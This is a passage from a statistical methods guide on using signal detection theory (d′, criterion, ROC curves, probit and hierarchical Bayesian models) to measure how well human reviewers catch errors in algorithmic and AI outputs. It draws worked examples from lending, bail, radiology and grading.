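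In the harsh version, teachers' marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark when the 5 supposedly came from a colleague and about 1.6 points when it supposedly came from an AI, a statistically significant difference. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

Even the hit rate cannot be calculated from these averages. An average gap of 1.6 would arise if 53% of teachers left the mark at 5 and the rest gave the fair 8, but also if every teacher raised it to 6.4. The researchers put the individual responses in a public archive, so an analyst could decide what counts as a rejection (any mark other than 5, for instance) and calculate H for each group of teachers. An individual teacher's hit rate cannot be estimated because each teacher made only one decision. F is unknown for both groups and individuals, so d′ and c are too.

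The missing F matters because the teachers could have let the AI's harsh marks stand for two reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of teachers rejected the harsh mark from a colleague and 60% rejected the same mark from an AI. If 10% would reject a correct mark from either source, d′ is 1.81 for the colleague's marks and 1.53 for the AI's, so teachers are worse at recognising the AI's errors. If instead they would reject 10% of a colleague's correct marks but only 6% of an AI's, d′ is 1.81 for both. Only c differs, at 0.38 for the colleague's marks and 0.65 for the AI's, so teachers recognise the errors equally well but are less willing to overrule an AI.

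Goulas and colleagues favour the second explanation, reluctance to overrule, because the list made the fair mark easy to work out. That is plausible, but the label might also have affected how carefully teachers read the list. Adding versions in which the suggested mark was correct would help settle the question. That mark could not be 5, because five answers worth two points each cannot add up to 5. The teachers marked another exercise before the experiment, but it had no suggested mark for them to reject.

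### Outcomes that nobody observes

When an output is a prediction, the reviewer's decision can prevent anyone from finding out whether the prediction was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender that had repayment data only for the loans its officers had approved. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives similar examples from bail, where researchers see reoffending only among released defendants, and from child welfare, where some outcomes appear only in cases that staff chose to investigate.

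For someone reviewing a lending system's recommendations, the gaps look like this.

| System recommends | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Repayment distinguishes a miss from a correct approval | No loan, so a hit and a false alarm look the same |
| Refusing | No loan, so a miss and a correct approval look the same | Repayment distinguishes a hit from a false alarm |

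For either recommendation, half of the outcomes are missing and neither H nor F can be calculated.

The simplest remedy is to use a different ground truth, such as an expert's judgement of whether the application met the lender's rules. Approving someone who met every rule then counts as correct even if they later default. This is often a fairer test of the reviewer. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that outcomes are a defensible measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for example that the person had enough information to learn the relevant probabilities.

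If repayment must be the standard, the lender could grant a small random share of the loans it would otherwise refuse and weight the results to account for the sampling. A court can hardly release defendants at random. It might try to infer the missing outcomes from similar defendants who were released, but the judge may have noticed something not in the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) compares algorithms with human decision-makers in that situation and obtains only a range of possible values.

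Randomising whether reviewers see the advice lets researchers estimate how it changes the error rate, even when they can't measure the error rate with or without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in a random subset of hearings. The judge could release a defendant without payment or require cash bail. Randomisation makes the expected share of defendants who would offend if released without payment the same with and without the advice. If the advice leads to ten fewer releases of these defendants per thousand hearings, it must also lead to cash bail for ten more of them. The same reasoning applies to defendants who would not offend, so the researchers could estimate the difference between the error rates with and without the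 advice. They found no significant improvement from the advice.

This design still does not give H or F. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants without payment and 70 of them offend. Anywhere from none to all of the other 300 might have offended. If the signal is a defendant who would offend, the judge's hit rate could be anything from 0 to 81%.

Random assignment of cases can also help to compare reviewers. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments that had been assigned to radiologists almost at random. Once a patient takes antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. But an undiagnosed patient who has it will tend to come back, so the researchers counted a miss when an undiagnosed patient returned with pneumonia within ten days.

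Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. If two radiologists see equally sick patients, the one who misses more cases must have a lower hit rate. If that radiologist also diagnoses pneumonia more often, he or she must raise more false alarms. A lower hit rate and a higher false-alarm rate mean lower sensitivity, so the two can be ranked without knowing which of the treated patients were ill. An organisation could rank some of its reviewers in the same way by assigning outputs to them at random, then comparing how often each reviewer overrides an output and how often each wrongly approves one. To estimate skill and threshold separately for every radiologist, Chan and colleagues needed a full statistical model with further assumptions.

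### When the ground truth is wrong

Expert judgements also have problems. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* describes a study of insurance claims that had no answer key. Asking experts to write one would have been costly, and its answers would have depended on which experts the researchers asked.

Random mistakes in the ground truth make a reviewer look less sensitive, and the effect is much larger when wrong outputs are rare. Suppose experts mislabel 5% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, independently of A's decisions. If the system's error rate is 10%, A's measured d′ falls from 1.80 to 1.42.

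At an error rate of 1%, measured d′ falls to 0.65. Of 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. The experts label 95 of these as wrong, but also 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs. Most of the errors that A appears to miss are therefore correct outputs. Measured c also rises from 1.15 to 1.72, which makes A look more lenient.

The remedy takes much less work than relabelling everything. Different experts can re-examine the 590 outputs labelled wrong, without seeing the first label, and the analyst can count as wrong only those that both experts label wrong. If the second check also has a random 5% error rate, only about 25 correct outputs remain mislabelled, and A's measured d′ recovers to 1.57. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* also mentions analysing a subset of the data more closely to uncover label errors, and notes that investigating them almost always requires experts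 in the field.

A second opinion will not catch mistakes that all the experts share, and some disagreements have no clear resolution. Dropping the contested cases would probably overstate the reviewer's performance, since these tend to be hard. It is better to have at least two experts judge each case independently, report how often they disagree, and calculate d′ and c with the contested cases labelled each way. If the conclusion depends on the labelling, the ground truth is not good enough to support it.

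### How many decisions are enough

Even perfect labels leave uncertainty due to chance. The standard error of d′ measures how much the estimate would vary if the same reviewer judged many fresh sets of outputs. *How to test for phasic modulation of neural and behavioural responses* credits the usual formula to Gourevitch and Galanter:

**SE(d′) = √[ H(1 − H) / (n_wrong · φ(z_H)²) + F(1 − F) / (n_correct · φ(z_F)²) ]**

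Here n_wrong and n_correct are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs reviewed, z_H and z_F mean z(H) and z(F), and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The variance of an observed hit rate is H(1 − H)/n_wrong. Dividing by φ(z_H)² converts it into the variance of z(H), because a small change in H changes z(H) by 1/φ(z_H) times as much. The second term is the corresponding variance for F, and the two variances add because the wrong and correct outputs are separate sets of cases.

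The margin for a 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times the standard error. The margin for c is half as wide as the margin for d′ because c is half the sum of the same two z-scores, with the sign reversed. For A's rates, H = 0.40 and F = 0.02, the margins are as follows.

| Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Margin for d′ | Margin for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | ±0.70 | ±0.35 |
| 20 | 1,980 | ±0.57 | ±0.29 |
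| 100 | 900 | ±0.31 | ±0.16 |
| 100 | 9,900 | ±0.25 | ±0.13 |

With 20 wrong and 180 correct outputs, A's true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.5. Adding 1,800 correct outputs narrows this range only a little, because there are still too few wrong ones. Very small samples are nearly useless. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* describes a test with 14 trials of each kind and a d′ of 1.13, where the standard error is 0.50 and the interval runs from about 0.15 to 2.1.

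The formula is an approximation that works well once there are about 50 to 100 cases of each kind. It is less accurate when a rate is close to 0 or 1, and a rate of exactly 0 or 1 needs a correction before d′ can be calculated. Comparing two reviewers requires more data than measuring one. If both have rates like A's and each has reviewed 100 wrong and 900 correct outputs, their d′ estimates must differ by about 0.44 before chance is an unlikely explanation.

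An analyst also should not put weighted counts into the formula. When the organisation checked A's 58 rejections and 94 of the approvals, weighting restored the totals to 100 wrong and 900 correct outputs, but the margin for d′ is almost ±0.6 instead of ±0.31. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from having found only six misses.

### Live work or a test set

If a system is wrong once in a hundred outputs, it takes about 2,000 verified reviews to collect 20 wrong outputs, and 10,000 to collect 100. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day would need 40 working days to collect 20 and 200 working days to collect 100, by which time the system may well have changed.

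Adding errors to the test set greatly reduces the number of reviews needed to estimate d′ precisely. If A reviews 1,000 outputs, the margin for d′ is ±0.81 when 10 are wrong, ±0.31 when 100 are wrong and ±0.26 when 300 are wrong. With 500 wrong outputs, the margin widens slightly to ±0.28 because fewer correct outputs are left for estimating F. Experimenters often make half the test set wrong, but there is little reason to do so.

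These figures hold only if A behaves the same way in the test as at work. People who rarely encounter errors may set a different threshold from people who encounter them often, so the c from an enriched test may not apply to ordinary review. People may also try harder if they know it is a test. Sensitivity depends on the choice of errors too, since obvious mistakes would give almost any reviewer a high d′. The safest errors to use are copies of mistakes the system has actually made.

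Organisations can avoid some of these problems by hiding known errors in live work. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals into the X-ray images that security screeners examine, then tells the screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS presents the technique as a way to keep people attentive, but it also allows organisations to measure a hit rate, because the correct answer for each planted item is known.

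A similar scheme for A could estimate H from planted errors and F from live outputs. F is easy to estimate when errors are rare. In 2,000 live reviews with a 1% error rate, about 1,980 outputs are correct, so the organisation only has to check the rejections, count the unjustified ones and divide by roughly 2,000. Planting 20 errors raises the share of wrong outputs to about 2%, while planting 100 raises it to nearly 6%. Planting more errors makes the estimate of H more precise but makes the work less like ordinary review. The organisation must also intercept the planted outputs that A approves before they reach anyone's benefits or medical record.

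## Calculating sensitivity and criterion for one reviewer and for many

A spreadsheet is enough to calculate d′ and c for one reviewer. A reviewer who has rejected 14 of 20 wrong outputs and 9 of 180 correct ones has an H of 0.70 and an F of 0.05. The Excel function NORM.S.INV converts these rates to z-scores of 0.524 and −1.645, and the formulas given earlier then give d′ = 2.17 and c = 0.56.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list the equivalent commands for SAS, SPSS and several other packages. Their worked example can be used to test a new spreadsheet, which should give a d′ of 2.00 and a c of −0.50 for an H of 0.9332 and an F of 0.3085.

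### When a rate is 0 or 1

The calculation fails if the reviewer rejects all or none of the outputs of one kind, because z(1) is infinite and z(0) is minus infinity. This happens often with small samples. Reviewer A, who rejects 2% of correct outputs, has a 36% chance of rejecting none in a set of 50.

The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total:

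**H = (wrong outputs rejected + 0.5) / (wrong outputs + 1)**

**F = (correct outputs rejected + 0.5) / (correct outputs + 1)**

Suppose a reviewer rejects all 20 wrong outputs and none of the 180 correct ones. Adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total makes H 20.5/21 = 0.976 and F 0.5/181 = 0.0028, which gives a d′ of about 4.8. The choice of 0.5 is arbitrary, and adding a different constant gives a quite different d′.

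| Correction | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to the count and 0.2 to the total | 0.995 | 0.0006 | 5.84 | 0.34 |
| Add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total (log-linear) | 0.976 | 0.0028 | 4.76 | 0.40 |
| Replace 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the total | 0.975 | 0.0028 | 4.73 | 0.41 |
| Add 1 to the count and 2 to the total | 0.955 | 0.0055 | 4.23 | 0.43 |

For the reviewer who rejected 14 wrong and 9 correct outputs, d′ ranges only from 2.07 to 2.16 across the three additions. For the flawless reviewer, d′ depends mostly on the correction and the number of cases. With the log-linear correction, a perfect score on 5 wrong and 45 correct outputs gives a d′ of 3.7, while a perfect score on 200 wrong and 1,800 correct outputs gives 6.3.

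Reporting a lower limit on d′ is more honest. If the reviewer's true d′ were below about 3.8, the probability of a perfect score on 20 wrong and 180 correct outputs would be less than 5%, wherever the reviewer put the threshold. The data provide no upper limit.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear correction with the 1/(2N) rule by simulating observers whose true d′ was known. The log-linear correction was usually more accurate and always underestimated d′, whereas the 1/(2N) rule could underestimate or overestimate it. Both were least accurate when the observer strongly favoured one answer. With a true d′ of 1, 100 trials and a false-alarm rate of 95%, estimates from the 1/(2N) rule averaged only 0.56.

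Few reviewers reject 95% of correct outputs, but because the model is symmetrical, the same shortfall would affect a reviewer who rejects 5% of wrong outputs and 0.4% of correct ones. A very lenient reviewer can therefore look less sensitive than they are.

There is no settled best correction. *Estimating sensitivity and bias in a yes/no task* judges corrections by their mean square error, which reflects both bias and variability, and prefers a "1/N" rule and an adaptive version of the log-linear one. It is best to choose a correction in advance and apply it to every reviewer, so that reviewers with extreme rates are not treated differently from the rest. Kostopoulou and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, did this with family doctors who read 48 written cases and decided whether to refer each patient urgently. Because some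 doctors had no hits or no false alarms, the researchers added 0.5 to every cell of every doctor's table.

### Why pooling reviewers misleads

When an analyst has ten reviewers and few errors per reviewer, adding up all the counts to calculate a single d′ can give a badly wrong result if some reviewers are stricter than others. The two reviewers below are equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, and they judge equal numbers of each kind.

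| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | 0.97 | 0.54 | 1.80 | −1.00 |
| Lenient reviewer | 0.46 | 0.03 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Average of the rates | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.14 | 0.00 |

The average rates suggest a mediocre, unbiased reviewer, which matches neither person. A manager might train them to spot errors, when the problem is that they apply different standards. Averaging their two values of d′ would have given the correct sensitivity, 1.80.

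Pooling can also overstate a team's sensitivity. Suppose the strict reviewer handles a difficult queue with 80 wrong and 320 correct outputs, and the lenient one handles an easy queue with 20 wrong and 580 correct. Most of the wrong outputs now go to the strict reviewer, who readily rejects outputs, and the pooled d′ is 1.93.

Pooling across cases causes the same problem. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 3 on simple cases and 0.6 on complicated ones, with the threshold halfway between the distributions for correct and wrong outputs in both. If half of the wrong outputs and half of the correct ones are simple, the pooled d′ is 1.51, below the average of 1.80.

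A pooled figure can also change when the reviewer's performance does not. For example, a reviewer might reject 2% of correct outputs, 83% of obvious errors and 7% of subtle ones. If the two kinds of error are equally common, H is 45% and d′ is 1.93. If the developer then fixes most of the obvious errors, leaving them as only a fifth of the remaining errors, H falls to 22% and d′ to 1.3. The reviewer would seem to have become worse at the job, although only the system has changed.

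Calculating d′ for each reviewer and averaging the results avoids the first problem but relies on individual estimates that may be poor. Hautus (1997), in *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data*, found in simulations that the average is less biased when each person has judged many cases, while the pooled figure is less biased when each has judged few. The number of cases at which the average becomes less biased depends on the true d′, the group's average bias and how much the criterion varies, none of which the analyst knows beforehand. A regression model avoids the choice between the two methods.

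### Sensitivity and criterion as a regression

Let x be +½ if an output is wrong and −½ if it is correct. Then

**z(P(reject)) = −c + d′·x**

where P(reject) is the probability that the reviewer rejects the output. For a wrong output the right-hand side is −c + d′/2, which is z(H). For a correct output it is −c − d′/2, which is z(F). The difference between these is d′, and their average is −c, so this is the same model as before in another form.

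Statisticians call it a probit regression, and any standard package can fit it to a table with one row per decision. The intercept is −c and the slope is d′. For reviewer A, they are −1.15 and 1.80. If the analyst codes x as 0 for correct outputs and 1 for wrong ones, the slope is still d′, but the intercept becomes z(F). Logistic regression, which many analysts use by habit, puts the coefficients on another scale, so its slope is not d′.

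*Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (Vuorre, 2017) compares hand calculation with regression on data from a memory experiment. One participant recognised 116 of 150 studied words and wrongly identified 40 of 150 new words as studied. The hand calculation gives a d′ of 1.37, and the regression gives 1.38, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.68.

For one reviewer, this adds little to the hand calculation and the standard error formula. The advantage comes with many reviewers, because the analyst can add terms for the ways in which reviewers and cases differ:

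**z(P(reject)) = −c + d′·x + u + v·x + w**

| Term | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| c | The typical reviewer's criterion |
| d′ | The typical reviewer's sensitivity |
| u | How much more readily this reviewer rejects than the typical one, so that their own criterion is c − u |
| v | How far this reviewer's sensitivity is above or below the typical one |
| w | How much more wrong this case looks, to every reviewer, than a typical case of its kind |

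The last three, u, v and w, are random effects. The model treats them as draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates how wide those curves are. In the example of the strict and lenient reviewers, u would be +1 for one and −1 for the other, and d′ would stay at 1.80.

Analysts often leave out w, the case effect. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, explain why this is a mistake in research on lie detection, where some speakers seem dishonest whether or not they are lying. Averaging over the speakers can bias the estimate of sensitivity and make it look more certain than it is. Algorithmic outputs differ in much the same way. If 30 reviewers judge the same 20 wrong outputs, they make 600 decisions about only 20 errors. Without w, the model treats each decision as if it concerned a different error, so the interval for d′ is too narrow.

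Estimating w requires several reviewers to judge the same outputs. In ordinary work, one person usually reviews each output, so the analyst can't tell whether that person approved it because it looked right or because of a momentary slip. A shared test set solves this. Without one, the analyst can add known features of the cases to the model, such as benefit type or document length.

The d′ from a model with case effects measures how well reviewers separate a typical wrong output from a typical correct one. A hand calculation also counts the variation between cases as noise, so the two values of d′ are not directly comparable. Dividing the model's d′ and c by √(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of w, gives the values that a typical reviewer would produce over all the cases. For example, with σ = 0.75, a d′ of 2.25 in the model corresponds to 1.80 by hand.

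### Testing whether a new interface changed d′ or c

Suppose an organisation redesigns its review screen and wants to know what the change did. Let g be 0 for the old screen and 1 for the new one. Leaving out the random effects for readability, the model is

**z(P(reject)) = −c + d′·x + a·g + s·g·x**

Here c and d′ are the criterion and sensitivity with the old screen. The coefficient a measures how far the new screen shifts reviewers towards rejection, so the new criterion is c − a. The coefficient s, on the interaction (the product of g and x), is the change in sensitivity. An interval for s that excludes zero is evidence that the new screen changed how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

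The next table starts from reviewer A's rates and shows three results that a new screen might have.

| Screen | H | F | d′ | c | a | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 1.15 | | |
| New, sensitivity improves | 0.50 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 0 | 0.50 |
| New, criterion falls | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0 |
| New, both change | 0.60 | 0.02 | 2.31 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

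In the last two rows, reviewers catch the same share of errors and differ only in whether they reject 6% or 2% of correct outputs. In the last row, c falls even though reviewers reject no more correct outputs than before, because c is measured from the halfway point between the curves, and that point moves when the curves move apart.

If the same reviewers use both screens, the model should also allow a and s to vary from one reviewer to another, since a design that helps novices may annoy experts. In the R package brms, which Vuorre uses, the full model takes one line:

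`reject ~ x * g + (x * g | reviewer) + (1 | case)`

Kostopoulou and colleagues used a regression of this general kind to test simultaneously how four characteristics of the doctors and their practices, including gender and experience, related to d′ and c. The regression needed no correction for doctors who had no hits or no false alarms.

An interval for s may include zero only because the trial was too small. At A's rates, even a change of 0.5 in d′ would be barely distinguishable from chance with 100 wrong and 900 correct outputs per screen.

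### Hierarchical Bayesian estimation

Most organisations have little data on each reviewer, particularly on how they judge wrong outputs. A hierarchical model compensates by using data from the whole team to improve the estimate for each person. Ordinary mixed-model software already does this to some extent. The Bayesian version also starts with a prior, the distribution of plausible values for each quantity before anyone looks at the data, and combines it with the data to produce a posterior, the updated distribution.

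The model has two levels. Each reviewer has their own d′ and c, which determine how likely they are to reject each kind of output. These values come from a distribution for the whole team, and the model estimates its average and spread from everyone's decisions together. Each reviewer's estimate therefore combines their own record with the team's. This partial pooling pulls estimates towards the average most strongly when a reviewer has judged few cases or has an extreme score.

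Suppose the reviewer with the perfect score is on a team whose other members have an average d′ of 1.8 and an average c of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for each.

| Perfect score on | d′ by hand, log-linear correction | d′ with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong and 180 correct outputs | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 200 wrong and 1,800 correct outputs | 6.3 | 4.5 |

With the smaller set, the 95% interval runs from roughly 2.4 to 3.6. The model needs no correction because it never calculates z(1) or z(0). Instead, it estimates which values of d′ and c could plausibly produce a perfect score, giving more weight to those more typical of this team.

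The method also suits data in which correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. Such data give a much more precise estimate of z(F) than of z(H), and the posterior for d′ and c reflects that difference. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, chose a hierarchical Bayesian model because their participants received correct AI advice more often than incorrect advice.

Partial pooling also gives a better estimate of how much reviewers really differ. If an analyst calculates d′ separately for each reviewer, chance widens the spread of the values. In Vuorre's data from 48 people, the standard deviation was 0.44 for the separate estimates and 0.42 in the hierarchical model. The gap is small because each person judged 300 words. It would be much wider for reviewers who had each seen 20 errors.

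The drawback is that if the reviewer with the perfect score really is exceptional, the model will underestimate them until they have judged many more cases. A new reviewer with almost no record will get an estimate close to the team average, whether or not they are average. Anyone who uses these estimates to judge individuals should also look at the intervals.

The model also assumes that the reviewers belong to one population. If a team mixes specialists and trainees, adding a term for the group keeps the model from pulling the two groups' estimates towards each other. With only three or four reviewers, the data provide little information about how much reviewers vary, so the prior largely determines how strongly the model pulls their estimates together. In that case, the analyst should repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and report whether the conclusions change.

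### A′, B″ and β

Some studies report other measures in place of d′ and c. A′ ("A-prime") is a measure of sensitivity that normally runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. When H is at least as large as F,

**A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]**

B″ ("B-double-prime") measures bias from −1 to 1. With the error as the signal, positive values mean a tendency to approve, and for H at least as large as F,

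**B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]**

β ("beta") is also a measure of bias. It is the height of the wrong-output curve at the threshold divided by the height of the correct-output curve there. A value of 1 means no bias, and higher values mean a tendency to approve. It is related to the other two measures by

**ln β = c·d′**

Applied to the three reviewers from the first example, the measures disagree in important ways.

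| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | A′ | c | β | B″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 7.98 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.81 | 0.89 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |

Reviewer B approves 94% of everything, but β and B″ show practically no bias. For someone who cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones, the two curves coincide, so β, the ratio of their heights, is 1 however readily the person approves. B″ fails for a similar reason. Both measures work worst for reviewers who approve nearly everything without telling the two kinds apart, and these are the reviewers an organisation most needs to find. When reviewers differ in d′, their values of β can differ even if their criteria are identical. β is still useful for calculating the best threshold for given error rates and costs, because that threshold is also expressed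 as a ratio of the curves' heights.

A′ has the opposite fault, since it changes with the threshold. Reviewers A and C have almost the same d′, but A′ is 0.83 for one and 0.89 for the other, so using A′ could make a stricter reviewer appear better at discriminating.

A′ and B″ make assumptions about the shape of the curves, although researchers have often preferred them in the belief that they do not. Macmillan and Creelman (1996) showed in *Triangles in ROC space* that B″ is equivalent to a version of β for logistic curves, which resemble bell curves with heavier tails. A′ behaves as if the curves were roughly logistic when sensitivity is low and rectangular when it is high. Macmillan and Creelman also sampled 40 of the articles that cited the original papers on these measures. In 28 of them the researchers had applied the measures to data, and 89% of those 28 gave the supposed lack of assumptions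 as the reason.

Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, still apply the label "nonparametric" to A′ and to B″D (a variant of B″) in a method for checking the explanations that recommender systems give. B″D is a safer measure of bias than B″ because it depends only on where the threshold lies. For reviewer B it is 0.99, which correctly indicates an extreme tendency to approve.

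A reader who meets any of these measures should look for H and F in the same study and calculate d′ and c from them. If the study gives only d′ and β, dividing ln β by d′ recovers c, though the result is unreliable when d′ is close to zero. d′ also assumes that the two curves are equally wide, which cannot be tested with a single pair of rates.

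## Using confidence ratings to draw a reviewer's ROC curve

An approve/reject record gives two numbers, H and F, and the model with equally wide curves has two unknowns, d′ and c. Some pair of d′ and c therefore fits any H and F between 0 and 1 exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. Reviewer A's rates of 0.40 and 0.02 fit equally wide curves with a d′ of 1.80, but they fit just as well if apparent wrongness varies much more among wrong outputs than among correct ones. The two versions differ only in how they predict A's rates would change if A became stricter or more lenient.

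Testing the model requires the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F at several thresholds. Plotting H against F gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Asking A how sure they are of each decision yields several points on the curve from a single batch of verified outputs. An organisation could instead tell A to be lenient in one session and strict in the next, but each point would then need its own batch.

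### Five points from six ratings

Suppose reviewer A uses a six-step scale from "certainly reject" to "certainly approve", with two steps for rejections and four for approvals. Approvals need more steps because A approves 94% of outputs, so most of A's doubts are about outputs that A approves.

| Step | Rating | Wrong outputs (of 100) | Correct outputs (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certainly reject | 25 | 6 |
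| 2 | Probably reject | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | Approve, with serious doubts | 12 | 45 |
| 4 | Approve, with some doubts | 14 | 110 |
| 5 | Probably approve | 16 | 247 |
| 6 | Certainly approve | 18 | 480 |

The analyst first counts only the outputs in step 1 as rejections, which gives an H of 25/100 and an F of 6/900. Adding step 2 gives 40/100 and 18/900, the rates from A's actual decisions. Adding step 3 gives the rates of a stricter A, who would also have rejected everything that raised serious doubts, and so on. Counting all six steps makes both rates 1 for any reviewer, so six ratings yield five useful points.

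| Steps counted as rejections | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.007 | −0.67 | −2.47 | 1.80 |
| 1–2 (actual decisions) | 0.40 | 0.020 | −0.25 | −2.05 | 1.80 |
| 1–3 | 0.52 | 0.070 | 0.05 | −1.48 | 1.53 |
| 1–4 | 0.66 | 0.192 | 0.41 | −0.87 | 1.28 |
| 1–5 | 0.82 | 0.467 | 0.92 | −0.08 | 1.00 |

If the two curves were equally wide, d′ would be about the same in every row. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* applies this check to individual listeners and shows one who passes and one who clearly fails. Reviewer A also fails, because d′ falls from 1.80 to 1.00 as the imaginary threshold becomes stricter, even though the reviewer, the outputs and the ratings stay the same.

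This changes the advice a supervisor should give A. Judging by the ratings, A would not perform much like C by adopting a stricter threshold, even though their d′ values are nearly the same. Reviewer C in the first example caught 82 of 100 wrong outputs and rejected 166 of 900 correct ones. If A's threshold were strict enough to reject 173 correct outputs, A would catch only 66 wrong ones. C is the better reviewer when each rejects about that many correct outputs, which comparing their d′ values could not reveal.

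### When the curves differ in width

The z-scores show what is wrong with the equal-width model. Let the correct-output curve have its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong-output curve a centre at μ and a standard deviation of σ. For a threshold at k, the false-alarm rate still gives k = −z(F). The distance from the threshold to the centre of the wrong-output curve is μ − k, or (μ − k)/σ in that curve's own standard deviations, so

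**z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) · z(F)**

Plotting z(H) against z(F) should therefore give a straight line, called the z-ROC. Its slope is 1/σ, the standard deviation of the correct-output curve divided by that of the wrong-output curve. Swets pointed out that using d′ amounts to assuming a slope of 1.

For A, joining the first and last points by hand gives a slope of 0.66, and Excel's SLOPE function, which fits a least-squares line to all five points, gives 0.64. A slope of 0.64 means that the wrong-output curve is about 1.6 times as wide as the correct-output curve. With 100 wrong outputs, the 95% margin is roughly ±0.15, so a slope this far below 1 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 wrong and 180 correct outputs, the margin would be about ±0.35, and the analyst could hardly tell 0.64 from 1. These margins are calculated from the counts at each step. A spreadsheet's standard error for the line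 is wrong here because each point includes all the decisions counted in the previous one.

Slopes below 1 are common. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Binormal model* notes that most ROC datasets fit a signal curve that is wider than the noise curve. *Stage 2 Registered Report* found a median slope of 0.86 in a visual detection experiment. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) report in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* that slopes in recognition memory studies average about 0.8, with some individuals as low as 0.5 and others above 1.

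The same is plausibly true of reviewers, because wrong outputs vary more than correct ones. Errors range from an impossible date of birth to a subtly misapplied rule, and a reviewer who spots nearly all of the first kind and almost none of the second will have a very wide wrong-output curve. A low slope can't confirm this explanation, though, since approving some cases without examining them also lowers the slope.

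### A sensitivity measure for unequal curves

When the widths differ, "the distance between the centres in standard deviations" is ambiguous because there are two standard deviations to choose from. The measure d_a uses their root mean square, √[(1 + σ²)/2]. If s is the slope of the z-ROC, this works out as

**d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] · [z(H) − s·z(F)]**

With s = 1, the formula reduces to d′. For A, with s = 0.64, the square root is 1.19, and the actual decisions give 1.19 × (−0.25 + 0.64 × 2.05) = 1.26.

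| Steps counted as rejections | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.08 |
| 1–2 | 1.80 | 1.26 |
| 1–3 | 1.53 | 1.18 |
| 1–4 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 1–5 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

The gap between the highest and lowest values shrinks from 0.80 to 0.18. Most of the remaining gap is noise in the first two rows, where F is based on 6 and 18 outputs.

The drift in d′ matters most when someone compares two conditions. Suppose a manager tells A to reject anything that raises even some doubt, and A complies. H rises to 0.66, F rises to 0.19, and d′ falls from 1.80 to 1.28. An analyst who has only the approve/reject decisions would conclude that the instruction made A worse at recognising errors, although A's judgement of every output is unchanged.

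To measure how often this kind of mistake occurs, Levi and colleagues simulated memory experiments in which two conditions had identical sensitivity and differed only in bias. They ran 10,000 experiments for each of 1,962 combinations of assumptions. A sound measure should show a significant difference in about 5% of these experiments. When the bell curves had different widths, d′, A′ and the simple difference H − F all exceeded that rate. Earlier simulations by Rotello and colleagues had found that more participants and more trials could push the error rate towards 100%, so that a false result would replicate almost every time. Of the five measures Levi and colleagues tested, only d_a kept an error rate near 5% for bell curves of any width. It failed when the simulated evidence had rectangular distributions, so it also depends on assumptions.

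Their procedure for estimating s is worth copying. They fitted a line for each person in each condition, required at least three usable points, and used the average of the person's two slopes for both conditions. A slope can't be estimated for a reviewer who gave no ratings, and using the typical 0.8 from memory research only partly solves the problem. With that value, A's d_a would still differ between the actual decisions (1.53) and the strictest threshold (1.08).

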